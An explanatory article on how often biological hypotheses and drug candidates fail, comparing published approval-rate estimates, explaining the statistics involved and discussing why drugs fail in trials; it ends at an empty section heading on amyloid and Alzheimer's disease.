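# How Often Biological Hypotheses and Drug Candidates Fail, and How Much Weight an Early Lead Deserves

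## What is an early lead, and what does it mean for one to fail?

Drug development usually starts from an early lead, which is a finding from a computer analysis, a cell experiment or an animal study that suggests a biological mechanism is real or a treatment may work. Most leads never become medicines. Many candidates drop out before human testing, and about nine in ten of those that reach it never win approval. The weight a new lead deserves therefore depends a good deal on how similar leads have fared.

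### From hypothesis to medicine

Suppose a research group finds that an enzyme, E, is unusually active in scarred livers. The group hypothesizes that E drives the scarring, so a drug that blocks E would slow it. E is then the target, the molecule in the body (usually a protein) that the drug should act on. So far this lead is only a correlation, and the group still has to validate the target. The review *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* describes validation as confirming that the molecule plays a part in the disease and that changing its activity would help.

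Next the group screens a large collection of compounds against E, in the laboratory or in a computer model. A compound that shows the desired activity is a hit. According to *Past, Present, and Future Perspectives on Computer-Aided Drug Design Methodologies*, hits are usually weak, acting at micromolar concentrations, and not very selective. Chemists repeatedly alter the molecule until it works at nanomolar concentrations, roughly a thousandfold lower, and has little effect on most other proteins. They reserve the name "lead" for this improved molecule. In the wider sense, the first observation about E is already a lead.

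The group then tests the improved compound in cells and animals. In liver cells, it can check whether blocking E reduces scar tissue production. In animals, it can check whether the same thing happens in a living liver, how the body absorbs and clears the compound, and at what dose it becomes toxic. These studies are usually not very large, according to Biotility's *The Drug Development Process*, a University of Florida teaching page. Before the first human dose in the United States, the developer must send the animal data, manufacturing details and trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines there. The agency has 30 days to review them and rarely puts a trial on hold.

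Phase I looks for a tolerable dose and immediate side effects, mostly in healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs go straight to patients with the cancer. Phase II gives the drug to people who have the disease. It yields more safety data and some indication of effect, but FDA's public guide *Step 3* says these trials are too small to show whether the drug will be beneficial. Phase III is designed to answer that question, and it also supplies most of the safety data. The regulator then reviews the whole file. Monitoring continues after approval because a rare harm may appear only once thousands of people take the drug.

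The numbers of people and the lengths of individual trials below also come from the FDA guide. The durations of full stages, from Phase I to review, come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, which cites data from 2011 to 2020 on drugs that reached approval. The discovery figure comes from *DrugGym*, a paper on simulating the economics of drug discovery.

| Stage | What it tests | On how many | One trial or review | Whole stage |
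|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Whether any compound acts usefully on the target | Thousands of compounds | – | Can exceed 4.5 years |
| Cell and animal studies | Toxicity, dose, signs of effect | Cells and small groups of animals | – | No standard figure |
| Phase I | Tolerable dose, immediate side effects | 20–100 people | Several months | 2.3 years |
| Phase II | Side effects and early signs of benefit in patients | Up to several hundred people | Several months to 2 years | 3.6 years |
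| Phase III | Benefit to a specific group of patients | 300–3,000 people | 1–4 years | 3.3 years |
| Regulatory review | Whether benefits outweigh risks | The full file | 6–10 months | 1.3 years |
| Use | Rare or late harms | Several thousand people in follow-up trials | – | As long as the drug is on sale |

A stage lasts longer than its trials partly because of the pauses between them. In *Global Trends in R&D 2025*, Roland (2025), who works for IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, put these pauses at 17 months over a typical development path and the time needed to enrol patients in a trial at about 16 months. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives a median of 10 years from the start of Phase I to approval in 2025. Small changes in this series mean little, since the figure for 2024 was 9.3 years in Roland's article and 8.9 a year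 later in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The paper on orphan diseases cites another estimate, with a median of 8.3 years. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of six decades of data on drug failure, puts the average at more than 13 years when discovery is included.

### Three claims that travel together

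A reported lead such as "blocking E reverses liver scarring" can involve three different claims: that the observation recurs when somebody repeats the experiment, that the mechanism operates in human patients, and that a regulator will approve a product based on it.

Suppose that blocking E in mice cuts scarring by 40%, and that five other laboratories repeat the experiment and get about the same result. A company then gives the drug to patients, but their livers go on scarring at the old pace because in people a second enzyme takes over when the drug blocks E. The mouse work was sound and would replicate again, but it has not led to a medicine. Or suppose that E does drive scarring in people, but the dose needed to block it damages the kidneys. In that case the mechanism operates in patients, but there is still no medicine.

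A drug can also win approval even though the hypothesis behind it is wrong, because a drug aimed at E might help patients for a reason unrelated to E.

Approval also depends on rules, and the rules change. US law requires substantial evidence that a drug is effective. FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) repeats that the benefits must also outweigh the risks. The FDA historically relied on two clinical trials. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced on the agency's behalf, in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, that one sound trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. Confirmatory evidence can mean a result in a related disease, data on similar drugs, or a well-understood mechanism. Prasad and Makary deny that this lowers the standard. They argue that the two-trial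 rule made most sense when developers tested substances whose workings nobody understood, and that a poorly designed trial misleads no matter how often it is repeated. Their argument relies on biological understanding to supply some of the evidence that a second trial would have provided, so its strength depends on how often drugs with well-understood mechanisms fail in patients.

### The statistical terms

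The effect size is how large a difference a treatment makes. In the mouse example, if scar tissue takes up 10% of the liver in untreated animals and 6% in treated ones, the effect size is 4 percentage points.

Mice differ from one another, so a gap of that kind might arise by luck. A p-value of 0.03 means that, if the drug did nothing, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 3 of every 100 such experiments. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that every other assumption behind the calculation must also hold, including the assumption that nobody chose this analysis because its p-value was small. The figure does not mean that the drug has a 3% chance of being useless, though people with training often make that error. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant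 results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers, clinicians and statisticians read such results, with more than 15,000 participants, and found widespread misunderstandings in every group.

The significance threshold is the cut-off below which researchers call a result "statistically significant". They are supposed to fix it before they see the data, usually at 0.05. If a laboratory tests 100 inert compounds at that threshold, about 5 will pass by luck. About half of those will look harmful, and the other 2 or 3 will look like treatments. Prasad and Makary use the same reasoning to calculate that an inert drug would pass a single trial 250 times in 10,000, and two trials in a row about 6 times in 10,000.

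The FDA's draft guidance notes that in a large enough trial, a benefit may be statistically significant but too small for patients to care about. Conversely, a result may matter even if it isn't statistically significant. Greenland and colleagues imagine two trials that both find a difference of 3 between the treatment groups, but one is twice as precise as the other. The p-value is 0.003 in the more precise trial and 0.13 in the other. The trials seem to conflict if they are judged only by statistical significance, although they found the same difference.

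Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. With 80% power, 20 of 100 experiments on drugs that truly have that effect would fail to reach significance. Greenland and colleagues calculate that two such experiments would both reach significance only 64% of the time, and that just one of the two would do so 32% of the time. A single failed repeat is therefore weak evidence that the original finding was wrong.

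The prior probability is how probable a hypothesis is before the new evidence comes in, and none of these quantities measures it. If 10 of 100 comparable ideas about liver enzymes had turned out to be right, 10% would be a reasonable prior for E. According to the FDA guidance, how often a trial leads to a false conclusion of effectiveness depends on the prior probability as well as on power and threshold, and the agency may ask for a stricter threshold than usual when the prior is low.

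A prior often starts from a base rate, the share of cases in a reference class that turn out a given way. The base rate leaves out the particulars of the new case, and choosing the reference class takes judgement. Suppose regulators approved 20 of 200 earlier drugs, a base rate of 10%. Suppose also that 25 of the 200 were for liver scarring and only 1 of those was approved, a base rate of 4%. The drug against E belongs to both classes. The liver drugs resemble it more closely, but one success in 25 is weak evidence because one more approval would have doubled the rate.

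### Failure out of what?

Much of the disagreement among published failure rates comes from the choice of denominator. Analysts of drug development often count programmes, which Roland defines as one drug in one disease. If a company tests a drug in three diseases and wins approval in one, the success rate is one out of one by drug and one out of three by programme. Filipova and colleagues count drug candidates that enter Phase I, and classify those that never obtain marketing authorisation as failures. Their figure of fewer than one success in ten excludes everything that stopped in the laboratory.

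Earlier in the pipeline, the failure rate depends even more on whether one counts compounds or projects. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* estimates that 1 or 2 of every 10,000 starting compounds lead to an approved drug, a failure rate above 99.9%. *Simulating the drug discovery pipeline* uses success rates from earlier work by Paul and colleagues of 80%, 75%, 85% and 69% for the successive steps between choosing a target and starting human trials. Multiplied together, these rates imply that about 35% of projects reach human trials. The two figures are compatible because a project may screen thousands of compounds and needs only one good one. If a tenth of the drugs that enter trials then win approval, 3 or 4 projects in 100 produce an approved drug.

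Published claims and animal-tested therapies are two more populations, and members of either may never be tested at the next stage. Most papers reporting that an enzyme matters in a disease do not lead to a drug project. A claim that nobody has tried to repeat has not failed, and a therapy that worked in mice may go no further because no company wanted to pay for a trial. Multiplying the share of laboratory findings that replicate by the share of animal-tested therapies that reach approval therefore does not give a lead's chance of success.

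The failure count also depends on how long the drugs have been followed. For multiple sclerosis drugs, *Which experimental factors govern successful animal-to-human translation in multiple sclerosis drug development?* reports a median of 4 years from the first animal study to the first trial in patients, 9 years to approval and 11 years to failure in the clinic, though these medians rest on small numbers of drugs. A therapy first tested in animals five years ago has probably neither succeeded nor failed yet, and counting it as a failure makes the failure rate look higher than it is.

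Human trials have the best records. A developer must file with the FDA before starting one in the United States, and approvals are public, so it is possible to count how many drugs enter trials and how many are approved. Nobody has to report a screen that found nothing or a mouse study that ended a project, so there is little data on the discovery steps beyond the percentages from Paul and colleagues. *DrugGym* gives a similar figure, that half of discovery projects never produce a candidate for preclinical development, but the two estimates may well come from the same source. It therefore makes sense to start with the trials and work backwards to the laboratory.

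## What share of drugs that enter human trials are approved?

About 7% to 10% of programmes that enter Phase I end in approval. Counting drugs instead, with approval in any disease being enough, the share is about 13% to 15%. Most of the recent estimates fall into one of these ranges. The main exception is a set of considerably higher figures from a team that filled gaps in the trial records.

### The main estimates

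The familiar figure of one in ten comes from *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs* (Hay, Thomas and colleagues, 2014), which put the likelihood of approval from Phase I at 10.4%. The data covered 7,372 programmes from 835 companies for 2003 to 2011. They came from BioMedTracker, a commercial database whose analysts follow each drug through press releases, investor calls and medical meetings.

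Later analyses of the same database found lower approval rates. A 2021 report by the trade association BIO and Citeline, the data company that sells access to the database, gave 7.9% for 2011–2020. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper for Citeline, gave 6.7% for 2014–2023.

Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, used a much larger set of records, with 406,038 entries on 21,143 compounds between 2000 and 2015. There were too many entries to read by hand, so they wrote an algorithm to reconstruct each programme's path from its trials. They estimated that 13.8% of industry-sponsored programmes that entered human trials led to approval.

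Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, calculated an overall success rate without breaking it down by phase. They counted 2,092 active ingredients that 18 large companies had in trials between 2006 and 2022, and 274 new drugs that the FDA approved for those companies in the same years. Their headline rate of 14.3% is the average of the 18 company rates, so Novo Nordisk, with 29 ingredients, counts as much as Pfizer, with 234. Dividing total approvals by total ingredients gives 13.1%.

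| Source | Years | Sample | Unit | Method | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues | 2003–2011 | 7,372 programmes | Programme | Product of phase rates | 10.4% |
| Hay and colleagues | 2003–2011 | 4,451 drugs | Drug, in its main disease | Product of phase rates | 15.3% |
| Citeline and BIO report | 2011–2020 | 9,704 programmes | Programme | Product of phase rates | 7.9% |
| Chancellor | 2014–2023 | 10,954 programmes | Programme | Product of phase rates | 6.7% |
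| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | 41,040 programmes | Programme | Path tracing | 13.8% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Same records | Programme | Product of phase rates | 6.9% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | 16,467 programmes | Drug, in its main disease | Path tracing | 21.6% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2006–2022 | 2,092 active ingredients | Drug | Approvals divided by entrants | 13.1% (14.3% as a company average) |

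### From Phase I to approval, step by step

Chancellor reaches 6.7% by multiplying four phase success rates. The table below applies them to 1,000 imaginary programmes.

| Stage | Share that moves on | Programmes left from 1,000 | Chance of approval on entering the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 | 6.7% |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 | 14.1% |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 | 50.5% |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | 67 | 91.8% |

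Phase II has the lowest success rate, but more programmes end in Phase I (527 of the original 1,000) than in Phase II (341). Getting through Phase II improves a programme's prospects most, raising its chance of approval from about 14% to about 50%.

The high approval rate at the last step includes drugs that needed more than one review. Hay and colleagues separately counted FDA decisions from 2005 to 2011 and found that the agency approved 57% of applications at the first review and 86% by the third.

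The history of these 1,000 programmes is hypothetical. Few drugs enter Phase I and finish review within the period a database covers, so analysts take the Phase I rate from drugs that left Phase I in those years and the Phase III rate from other, mostly older, drugs. If companies have changed what they put into trials in the meantime, the product of these rates won't exactly match the approval rate of either group.

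### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from whether analysts count drugs or programmes. In the data of Hay and colleagues, the approval rate is 15.3% for drugs and 10.4% for programmes. The higher figure is something of a best case, because BioMedTracker marks one disease as a drug's main one and, if the drug fails there, moves the label to the most advanced disease still in testing.

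Hay and colleagues exclude programmes that are still running when the count ends. If 100 drugs are in Phase II, and 50 move on, 20 stop and 30 are still running, they report a success rate of 50 out of 70, or 71%. This is accurate if the remaining 30 eventually split in about the same way, but too high if companies let weak programmes linger. Schuhmacher and colleagues keep every ingredient in the denominator, including any that entered trials in 2021 and had no time to be approved. Some of the approvals early in their window presumably went to drugs that had begun testing before it. These two errors roughly cancel if companies start about the same number of drugs each year, but if that number is growing, the calculated rate is too low.

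Companies do not always announce that they have dropped a drug, so anyone calculating an approval rate has to decide when to count an inactive programme as a failure. Wong and colleagues do so if the programme's last trial ended more than a set time before the end of their data and nothing followed. The limit is 360 days for Phase I, 540 for Phase II and 900 for Phase III. BioMedTracker's analysts count a programme as failed only after clear evidence that the company has stopped, or after several years without contact with regulators. A slow programme may therefore be a failure in one dataset and missing from the calculation in the other.

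Gaps in the records can have a larger effect than any of these choices. Suppose 100 programmes enter Phase I, 40 go on to Phase II, 20 to Phase III and 10 to approval, but the database lacks the Phase II trials of 8 programmes that reached Phase III. An analyst who counts only recorded moves sees 32 of 100 programmes enter Phase II, 12 of those 32 enter Phase III, and 10 of 20 win approval. These rates multiply to 6%, although the true share is 10%. Wong and colleagues avoid the problem by inferring that a drug in Phase III passed Phase II. From their own records, they get 13.8% by this method and 6.9% by multiplying the rates for recorded moves.

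Path tracing is also biased. For the overall rate, Wong and colleagues drop every programme that is still in progress. Programmes that fail in Phase I finish years before those that win approval, so the remaining sample probably includes too many failures. For cancer, the three phase rates (57.6%, 32.7% and 35.5%) multiply to 6.7%, but the paper's overall rate is 3.4%, which gives an idea of the size of the effect. On the other hand, if many Phase I failures never entered the records, the overall rate of 13.8% for all drugs is too high. It is hard to tell which error is larger, so the figure deserves less weight than the sample size might suggest.

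The approval rate also depends on which companies are counted. According to Schuhmacher and colleagues, 65% of the new drugs that the FDA approved for major companies between 2015 and 2021 came from outside those companies, mostly from biotech firms. When a large company buys a drug after good early trials and wins approval, its success rate includes that approval but not the seller's failures. Hay and colleagues cite earlier work by DiMasi and colleagues on 50 large companies, which found a success rate of 19% for all their drugs and 16% for those they had discovered themselves. Schuhmacher and colleagues also report rates for single companies, from 8% at AbbVie to 23% at Amgen, but these rest on 7 and 13 approvals and are weak evidence of which company is better at choosing drugs.

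Finally, some programmes test drugs that are not entirely new. Hay and colleagues found a 20.0% likelihood of approval for a class made up largely of new formulations and combinations of approved products. The rate was 14.6% for biologics, such as antibodies and enzymes, and 7.5% for new molecular entities, which are mostly small molecules. For a lead that would become an entirely new small molecule, 7.5% would have been a better starting point than 10.4%, even when 10.4% was the overall rate.

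### Differences between diseases

In Chancellor's data, the likelihood of approval from Phase I is highest in haematology (diseases of the blood) at 19.1% and dermatology at 17.0%, and lowest in oncology at 4.7% and respiratory disease at 4.5%. The three datasets that report rates by disease agree on cancer but on little else, so for other diseases, the rate from any one dataset may be a poor base rate for a new lead.

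| Disease area | Hay and colleagues, 2003–2011 | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 | Chancellor, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 6.7% | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Cardiovascular | 7.1% | 25.5% | 6.0% |
| Neurology | 9.4% | 15.0% | 5.3% |
| Respiratory | 11.1% | – | 4.5% |
| Autoimmune | 12.7% | 15.1% | 9.3% |
| Infectious disease | 16.7% | 25.2% | 8.4% |
| All diseases | 10.4% | 13.8% | 6.7% |

The disease categories differ somewhat between datasets. For example, Wong and colleagues put all diseases of the central nervous system together, and Chancellor lists psychiatry separately. But these differences probably don't fully explain why cardiovascular drugs do much better than average in one dataset and worse than average in the other two. Respiratory drugs fell from slightly above average to last place within a single database, though part of that drop may be chance, because Hay and colleagues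 had only 30 respiratory programmes that finished Phase III.

Cancer's low approval rate has several causes. Companies test the same cancer drug against many tumours, and Hay and colleagues found that 56% of cancer programmes were for something other than the drug's main disease, against 28% elsewhere. Counted by drug rather than by programme, the likelihood of approval in cancer was 13.2%, slightly below the average of 15.3%. Cancer drugs also did worse in Phase III, where 45% moved on, compared with 65% of other drugs. Hay and colleagues attribute this partly to the FDA wanting most of the decisive cancer trials to show longer survival, whereas a diabetes drug could succeed by lowering a blood marker of sugar levels, and an HIV drug by reducing the amount of virus in the blood. A disease area may therefore have a high approval rate because its biology is well understood, or because it has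 an accepted measurement that responds quickly to treatment.

### Has the rate fallen?

Filipova and colleagues collected 60 estimates of the failure rate from 25 publications and averaged them by decade. The mean was 89.7% in the 1960s, 80.8% in the 1970s and 79.5% in the 1980s. It then rose to 88.1% in the 1990s, 90.7% in the 2000s and 90.8% in the 2010s. Taken at face value, these averages mean that the chance of approval fell from about 20% in the 1980s to about 9% in the 2010s.

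These averages are rough because they give a study of 64 drugs the same weight as one of several thousand, and many of the studies cover overlapping sets of drugs. Before the 1990s, most of the data came from surveys of companies, often with fewer than 100 drugs. Several of the authors work for organisations that oppose animal testing or develop alternatives to it, though this matters more for their account of why drugs fail than for the counts.

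Studies have also changed what they count. According to Hay and colleagues, many older studies counted only the disease for which a drug had advanced furthest, and most published rates since the 1960s had ranged from one in five to one in eight. Those rates should be compared with a recent rate per drug, such as the 13.1% calculated from Schuhmacher and colleagues' totals. Measured this way, the chance of approval has fallen from about one in five in the 1980s to perhaps one in seven or eight, a much smaller decline than a drop to 6.7%.

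Smietana, Siatkowski and Møller, in *Trends in clinical success rates*, report that the share of drugs going from Phase I to launch fell from 16.4% in 1996–1999 to 7.5% in 2008–2011, then rose to 11.6% in 2012–2014.

The BioMedTracker series is the best evidence that the approval rate has fallen recently, because its unit and method stayed much the same while the rate went from 10.4% to 7.9% and then 6.7%. The last two periods overlap by seven years, so the rates in the years they don't share must differ by more than the averages do. Most of the change is in Phase I, where the success rate fell from 64.5% in Hay and colleagues' data to 47.3% in Chancellor's. If the Phase I rate had stayed at 64.5% and the other rates had changed as they did, the overall rate would be 9.1%.

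Chancellor attributes the fall in Phase I success to companies stopping weak drugs sooner. Companies used to test mainly for safety in healthy volunteers, but they increasingly enrol patients and look for early signs of an effect. If this fully explained the fall, the drugs that survived Phase I would be better on average, and Phase II success should have risen. Instead, it fell from 32.4% to 28.0%, and Phase III success also fell. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, a summary from Citeline's parent company, acknowledges that early stopping does not fully account for the drop, since Phase I is still largely a test of safety.

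Better records may explain part of the decline. Hay and colleagues thought their database missed some early failures because companies disclose less about Phase I than about later trials. If Citeline's analysts have since become better at finding those failures, the measured Phase I success rate would fall even if drugs were failing no more often. Neither Chancellor nor Norstella discusses this possibility.

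The growing share of cancer drugs also pulls the average down, but it cannot be the main cause, because the approval rate fell within every disease area that both analyses cover. For cancer drugs, it fell from 6.7% to 4.7%.

The remaining explanations are harder diseases and crowded fields. Norstella argues that companies have moved into diseases where nobody has yet shown that the targets matter, or where a new drug has to improve on good existing ones. Chancellor adds that companies pursued the easier targets first. Both explanations are plausible, and both would lower success rates in Phases II and III, which did fall. When a dozen companies develop similar cancer drugs, however, most will eventually stop for lack of a market, including some whose drugs work. If such failures have become more common, a new lead has worse commercial odds, but its biology may be as likely to be right as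 before.

Chancellor also suggests that a falling success rate may be a good sign, because it could mean that companies are taking on riskier diseases such as Alzheimer's. That may be so, but success rates alone cannot distinguish bold choices from poor ones. That would also require knowing how much the approved drugs helped patients.

The decline may have stopped for now. The IQVIA Institute reported better late-stage success in 2024. Roland (2026) reported in a blog post on IQVIA's *Global R&D Trends 2026* report that industry-wide success rates were unchanged in 2025, but that AI-enabled programmes at small companies did better than their peers in Phase I.

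### What approval leaves unproven

All these rates measure decisions by a regulator, usually the FDA. Hay and colleagues count a drug as approved even if it later left the market. They count a drug as a failure if its developer stopped developing it in the United States, even if European regulators approved it, as happened with the diabetes drug vildagliptin.

A drug can also be approved before anyone knows whether it benefits patients. Through accelerated approval, the FDA can allow a drug for a serious disease to be sold because it improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as tumour shrinkage. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. In 2008 the FDA gave bevacizumab (Avastin) accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no gain in survival,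 and in 2011 the agency withdrew the approval for that use, which a tally of approvals in 2009 would have counted as a success.

So the share of programmes that end in a treatment with a proven benefit is somewhat lower than the approval rate. The gap varies by disease and is probably widest where regulators accept surrogate measures that nobody has properly checked against survival or symptoms.

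### How new treatments fare against old ones

Despite the 7% success rate, new treatments fairly often beat existing ones when doctors compare them. *Treatment Success in Cancer* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) examined 117 Phase III cancer trials that finished between 1980 and 2010. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline ran 40 of them, and a publicly funded Canadian group, the NCIC Clinical Trials Group, ran 77. The sample is unusually complete because it includes unpublished trials. GlaxoSmithKline had agreed in 2004 to make all its trial results public as part of settling a lawsuit with the State of New York.

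The new treatment was significantly better on the trial's main measure in 42% of the company's comparisons and 25% of the Canadian group's. It was significantly worse in 1 of the company's 50 comparisons and 5 of the group's 84, and the rest were inconclusive. The investigators judged the new treatment superior more often, in 80% of the company's comparisons and 44% of the group's.

Some of the company's advantage comes from what it tested. Three-quarters of its comparisons involved anti-nausea drugs, and only 6% used survival as the main measure, compared with 48% of the Canadian group's. When Djulbegovic and colleagues pooled the survival results, the odds ratio was 0.91 for both sponsors. The odds of death were therefore slightly lower with the new treatment, but the margin of error in both sets of trials included no difference.

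Djulbegovic and colleagues had expected new treatments to do better than the treatments they were compared with about as often as they did worse. Investigators always hope the new treatment will prove better, but they should not be able to predict the result of a fair trial. If they could, there would be little reason to run it.

An even chance of beating the standard treatment in Phase III is compatible with a 7% likelihood of approval because the 7% is measured from the start of Phase I. At Chancellor's rates, only 132 of 1,000 programmes reach Phase III. If half of those succeeded there and were all then approved, 66 drugs would be approved, or 6.6% of the programmes that began. The Phase III trials also include many treatments that the approval statistics don't count as new drugs, such as radiotherapy and combinations of existing medicines. An even chance is therefore a reasonable expectation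 for a treatment that has come through Phase II, but far too optimistic for a drug about to enter Phase I.

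## Why do drugs fail, and does a failed drug mean a false hypothesis?

Most drugs that fail in human trials either do too little for patients or harm them. Both kinds of failure are evidence against the hypothesis behind the drug, but often weak evidence, because a drug can fail for reasons unrelated to its hypothesis.

### The recorded reasons

Filipova and colleagues, who compiled the failure rates by decade, also collected the reasons that 17 publications gave for failures in trials between 1963 and 2016. The publications contained 36 datasets of 8 to 503 drugs each. On average, 76.9% of failures had biological reasons: the drug did not work well enough, it was toxic, or the body absorbed, distributed or cleared it badly. This average, like those by decade, is unweighted, and the share ranged from 52% to 100%. Another 23.5% of failures had commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons.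 The two figures total slightly more than 100%, probably because some drugs failed for several reasons.

Drugs fail for different reasons at different phases. Phase I can reveal toxicity or poor absorption, but it rarely shows whether a drug works, because most of the volunteers are healthy. In late-stage trials, the most common reason for failure is lack of efficacy. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a reply to the critic Groenen, cites figures from Hwang and colleagues for drugs that failed late: 57% failed for lack of efficacy, 17% for safety and 22% for commercial reasons. It also cites an AstraZeneca review in which safety problems accounted for more than half of terminated projects. That review included projects that ended before human trials, when toxicity is easier to detect than lack of benefit.

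The same reply cites Kola and Landis, who found that poor absorption and clearance caused about 40% of failures in 1991 and less than 10% in 2000. Companies had largely solved one recorded cause of failure, but the overall failure rate did not fall. Groenen argues from this that other kinds of failure took its place, while Filipova and colleagues answer that Kola and Landis offered that explanation only as a possibility.

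Companies' stated reasons are only a rough guide to why drugs fail. A company that stops a drug often issues only a press announcement, and sometimes nothing, according to FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017). Filipova and colleagues counted undisclosed reasons as non-biological, so the biological share is probably higher than 77% if some of those reasons were poor results. A company may also prefer to tell investors that it changed strategy rather than that its drug had no effect. Some cases fit two categories, such as a drug that has no market because it works slightly less well than a competitor's.

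Even an honest entry of "lack of efficacy" leaves open whether the target was wrong, the dose too low or the trial badly designed. Groenen makes this objection, and Filipova and colleagues agree that they counted reported reasons and did not look for underlying causes. (They also disagree with Groenen about how much of the blame belongs to animal testing.)

### Why Phase II is the hardest stage

Phase II has the lowest success rate, 28% in Chancellor's data, because it is usually the first test of whether acting on the target helps patients. As with the liver enzyme E, good results in cells, mice and healthy volunteers don't show whether it will. Phase II is also the last stage before the expensive Phase III trials, so companies have a strong reason to drop a drug then if its results or market look doubtful.

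Promising Phase II results can fail to hold up in larger Phase III trials. The FDA report describes 22 drugs, vaccines and devices for which this happened. The Phase III trials failed to confirm efficacy in 14 cases, safety in 1 and both in 7. The agency picked the cases to illustrate the problem across many diseases, so they don't show how often it happens.

One example is lithium for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement and kills most patients within two to five years. Researchers gave 44 patients either riluzole, the only approved drug at the time, or riluzole plus lithium. After 15 months, everyone on lithium was alive, while 30% of the others, at most a dozen people, had died. King's College London then sponsored a placebo-controlled trial with more than 200 patients. After 18 months, 50% of the lithium group and 59% of the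 placebo group were alive, and the two groups' health had declined at about the same rate.

Small numbers are a less convincing explanation for the failure of recombinant factor VIIa, a manufactured clotting protein that doctors already used for haemophilia. Its developer, Novo Nordisk, hoped that it would also limit bleeding in the brain after a stroke. In a blinded, placebo-controlled trial of 399 patients, those who received it bled less, died less often and functioned better after 90 days. In the Phase III trial of nearly 850 patients, the drug again reduced bleeding. But about 20% of patients died whether they received it or not, disability was no less common, and harmful clots were more common among treated patients.

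In other cases, Phase II had measured only a biomarker, a laboratory value that investigators hope will track the disease. An experimental herpes vaccine produced antibody levels similar to those after natural infection. In Phase III, 4.2% of vaccinated people caught the virus, compared with 4.6% of those on placebo.

### How a drug can fail although its hypothesis is true

Suppose that E really does drive liver scarring. A drug against it could still fail in several ways.

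The dose might be too low to block E. Developers choose human doses partly from animal data, but the share of a swallowed dose that reaches the bloodstream can differ greatly between species. For the blood pressure drug moxonidine, it is 88% in people and 5% in rats (Filipova et al.).

The trial might enrol the wrong patients. If E matters in a third of patients, and blocking it helps 12 in 100 of those, the benefit in a trial open to everyone is 4 in 100. Detecting a benefit one-third as large takes about nine times as many patients, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. Companies can avoid this problem if they have a test for the right patients. GlaxoSmithKline gave its lung cancer vaccine only to people whose tumours carried the protein it targeted, about a third of patients with the most common form of the disease. The vaccine still failed in a trial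 of 2,272 people, so poor patient selection cannot explain every failure.

Treatment might also come too late. E could start the scarring but no longer matter once the damage sustains itself. A drug would then work only in people who do not yet have symptoms.

A drug might also cause harm unrelated to E. Eli Lilly's long-acting injection of olanzapine, an established schizophrenia drug, caused profound sedation after 0.07% of injections, possibly because some of the dose entered a blood vessel. The FDA approved the injection on condition that staff watch each patient for three hours. If the reaction had been much more common, an effective drug might have failed because of how it entered the body.

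Finally, the trial might be too small. If a drug cuts deaths from 20% to 16%, a trial with 100 patients in each group would reach statistical significance only about 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 1,450 patients per group.

How much a failure should lower confidence therefore depends on how likely the drug was to fail even if the hypothesis were true. Say the hypothesis about E starts with a 30% probability, and a drug programme would fail 70% of the time if it were true and 98% of the time if it were false. A failure then lowers the probability only to 23%. But if the trial was large and liver samples confirmed that the drug blocked E in suitable patients, a drug based on a true hypothesis would fail much less often, perhaps 20% of the time, and a failure would lower the probability to 8%.

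### How a drug can work although its hypothesis is false

Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017), in *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, examined MELK, a protein that several kinds of cancer cell were thought to need to grow. Some of the evidence came from RNA interference, which reduces production of a chosen protein but can also disturb others. Lin and colleagues instead disabled the MELK gene with CRISPR, a gene-editing method. Cells from breast cancer and six other cancers grew as well as before. OTS167, a drug already in clinical trials as a MELK blocker, still stopped cells without MELK from dividing.

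The group then tested more drugs the same way. Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019), in *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, removed each drug's supposed target from cancer cells and then added the drug. If the drug killed cells by acting on that target, it should have lost its effect. All ten drugs still killed the cells, The Hospitalist reported. Lin and colleagues traced the effect of one drug, OTS964, to a different protein, CDK11, which several types of cancer cell need.

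So whether OTS964 had shrunk patients' tumours or failed to, doctors would have attributed the result to the wrong protein. Ten drugs are too few to establish how common such errors are, and a drug that kills cells in a dish is still far from approval. But the experiments show that a drug's activity, even in cancer cells, is weak evidence for its stated mechanism unless someone has removed the target and checked whether the drug still works.

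A drug's failure can also discredit a good hypothesis if the drug doesn't work the way researchers thought. Iniparib entered trials as a blocker of PARP, an enzyme that helps cells repair DNA. In Phase II, it improved survival in an aggressive form of breast cancer. The FDA describes a Phase III trial of 519 patients in which median survival was 11.8 months with iniparib and 11.1 months without it, which was not a significant difference. Later laboratory work found that iniparib barely blocks PARP in cells, so the trials had not properly tested PARP as a target. Olaparib, which does block PARP, won US approval for some ovarian cancers in 2014 and for some breast cancers in 2018.

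### Amyloid and Alzheimer's disease

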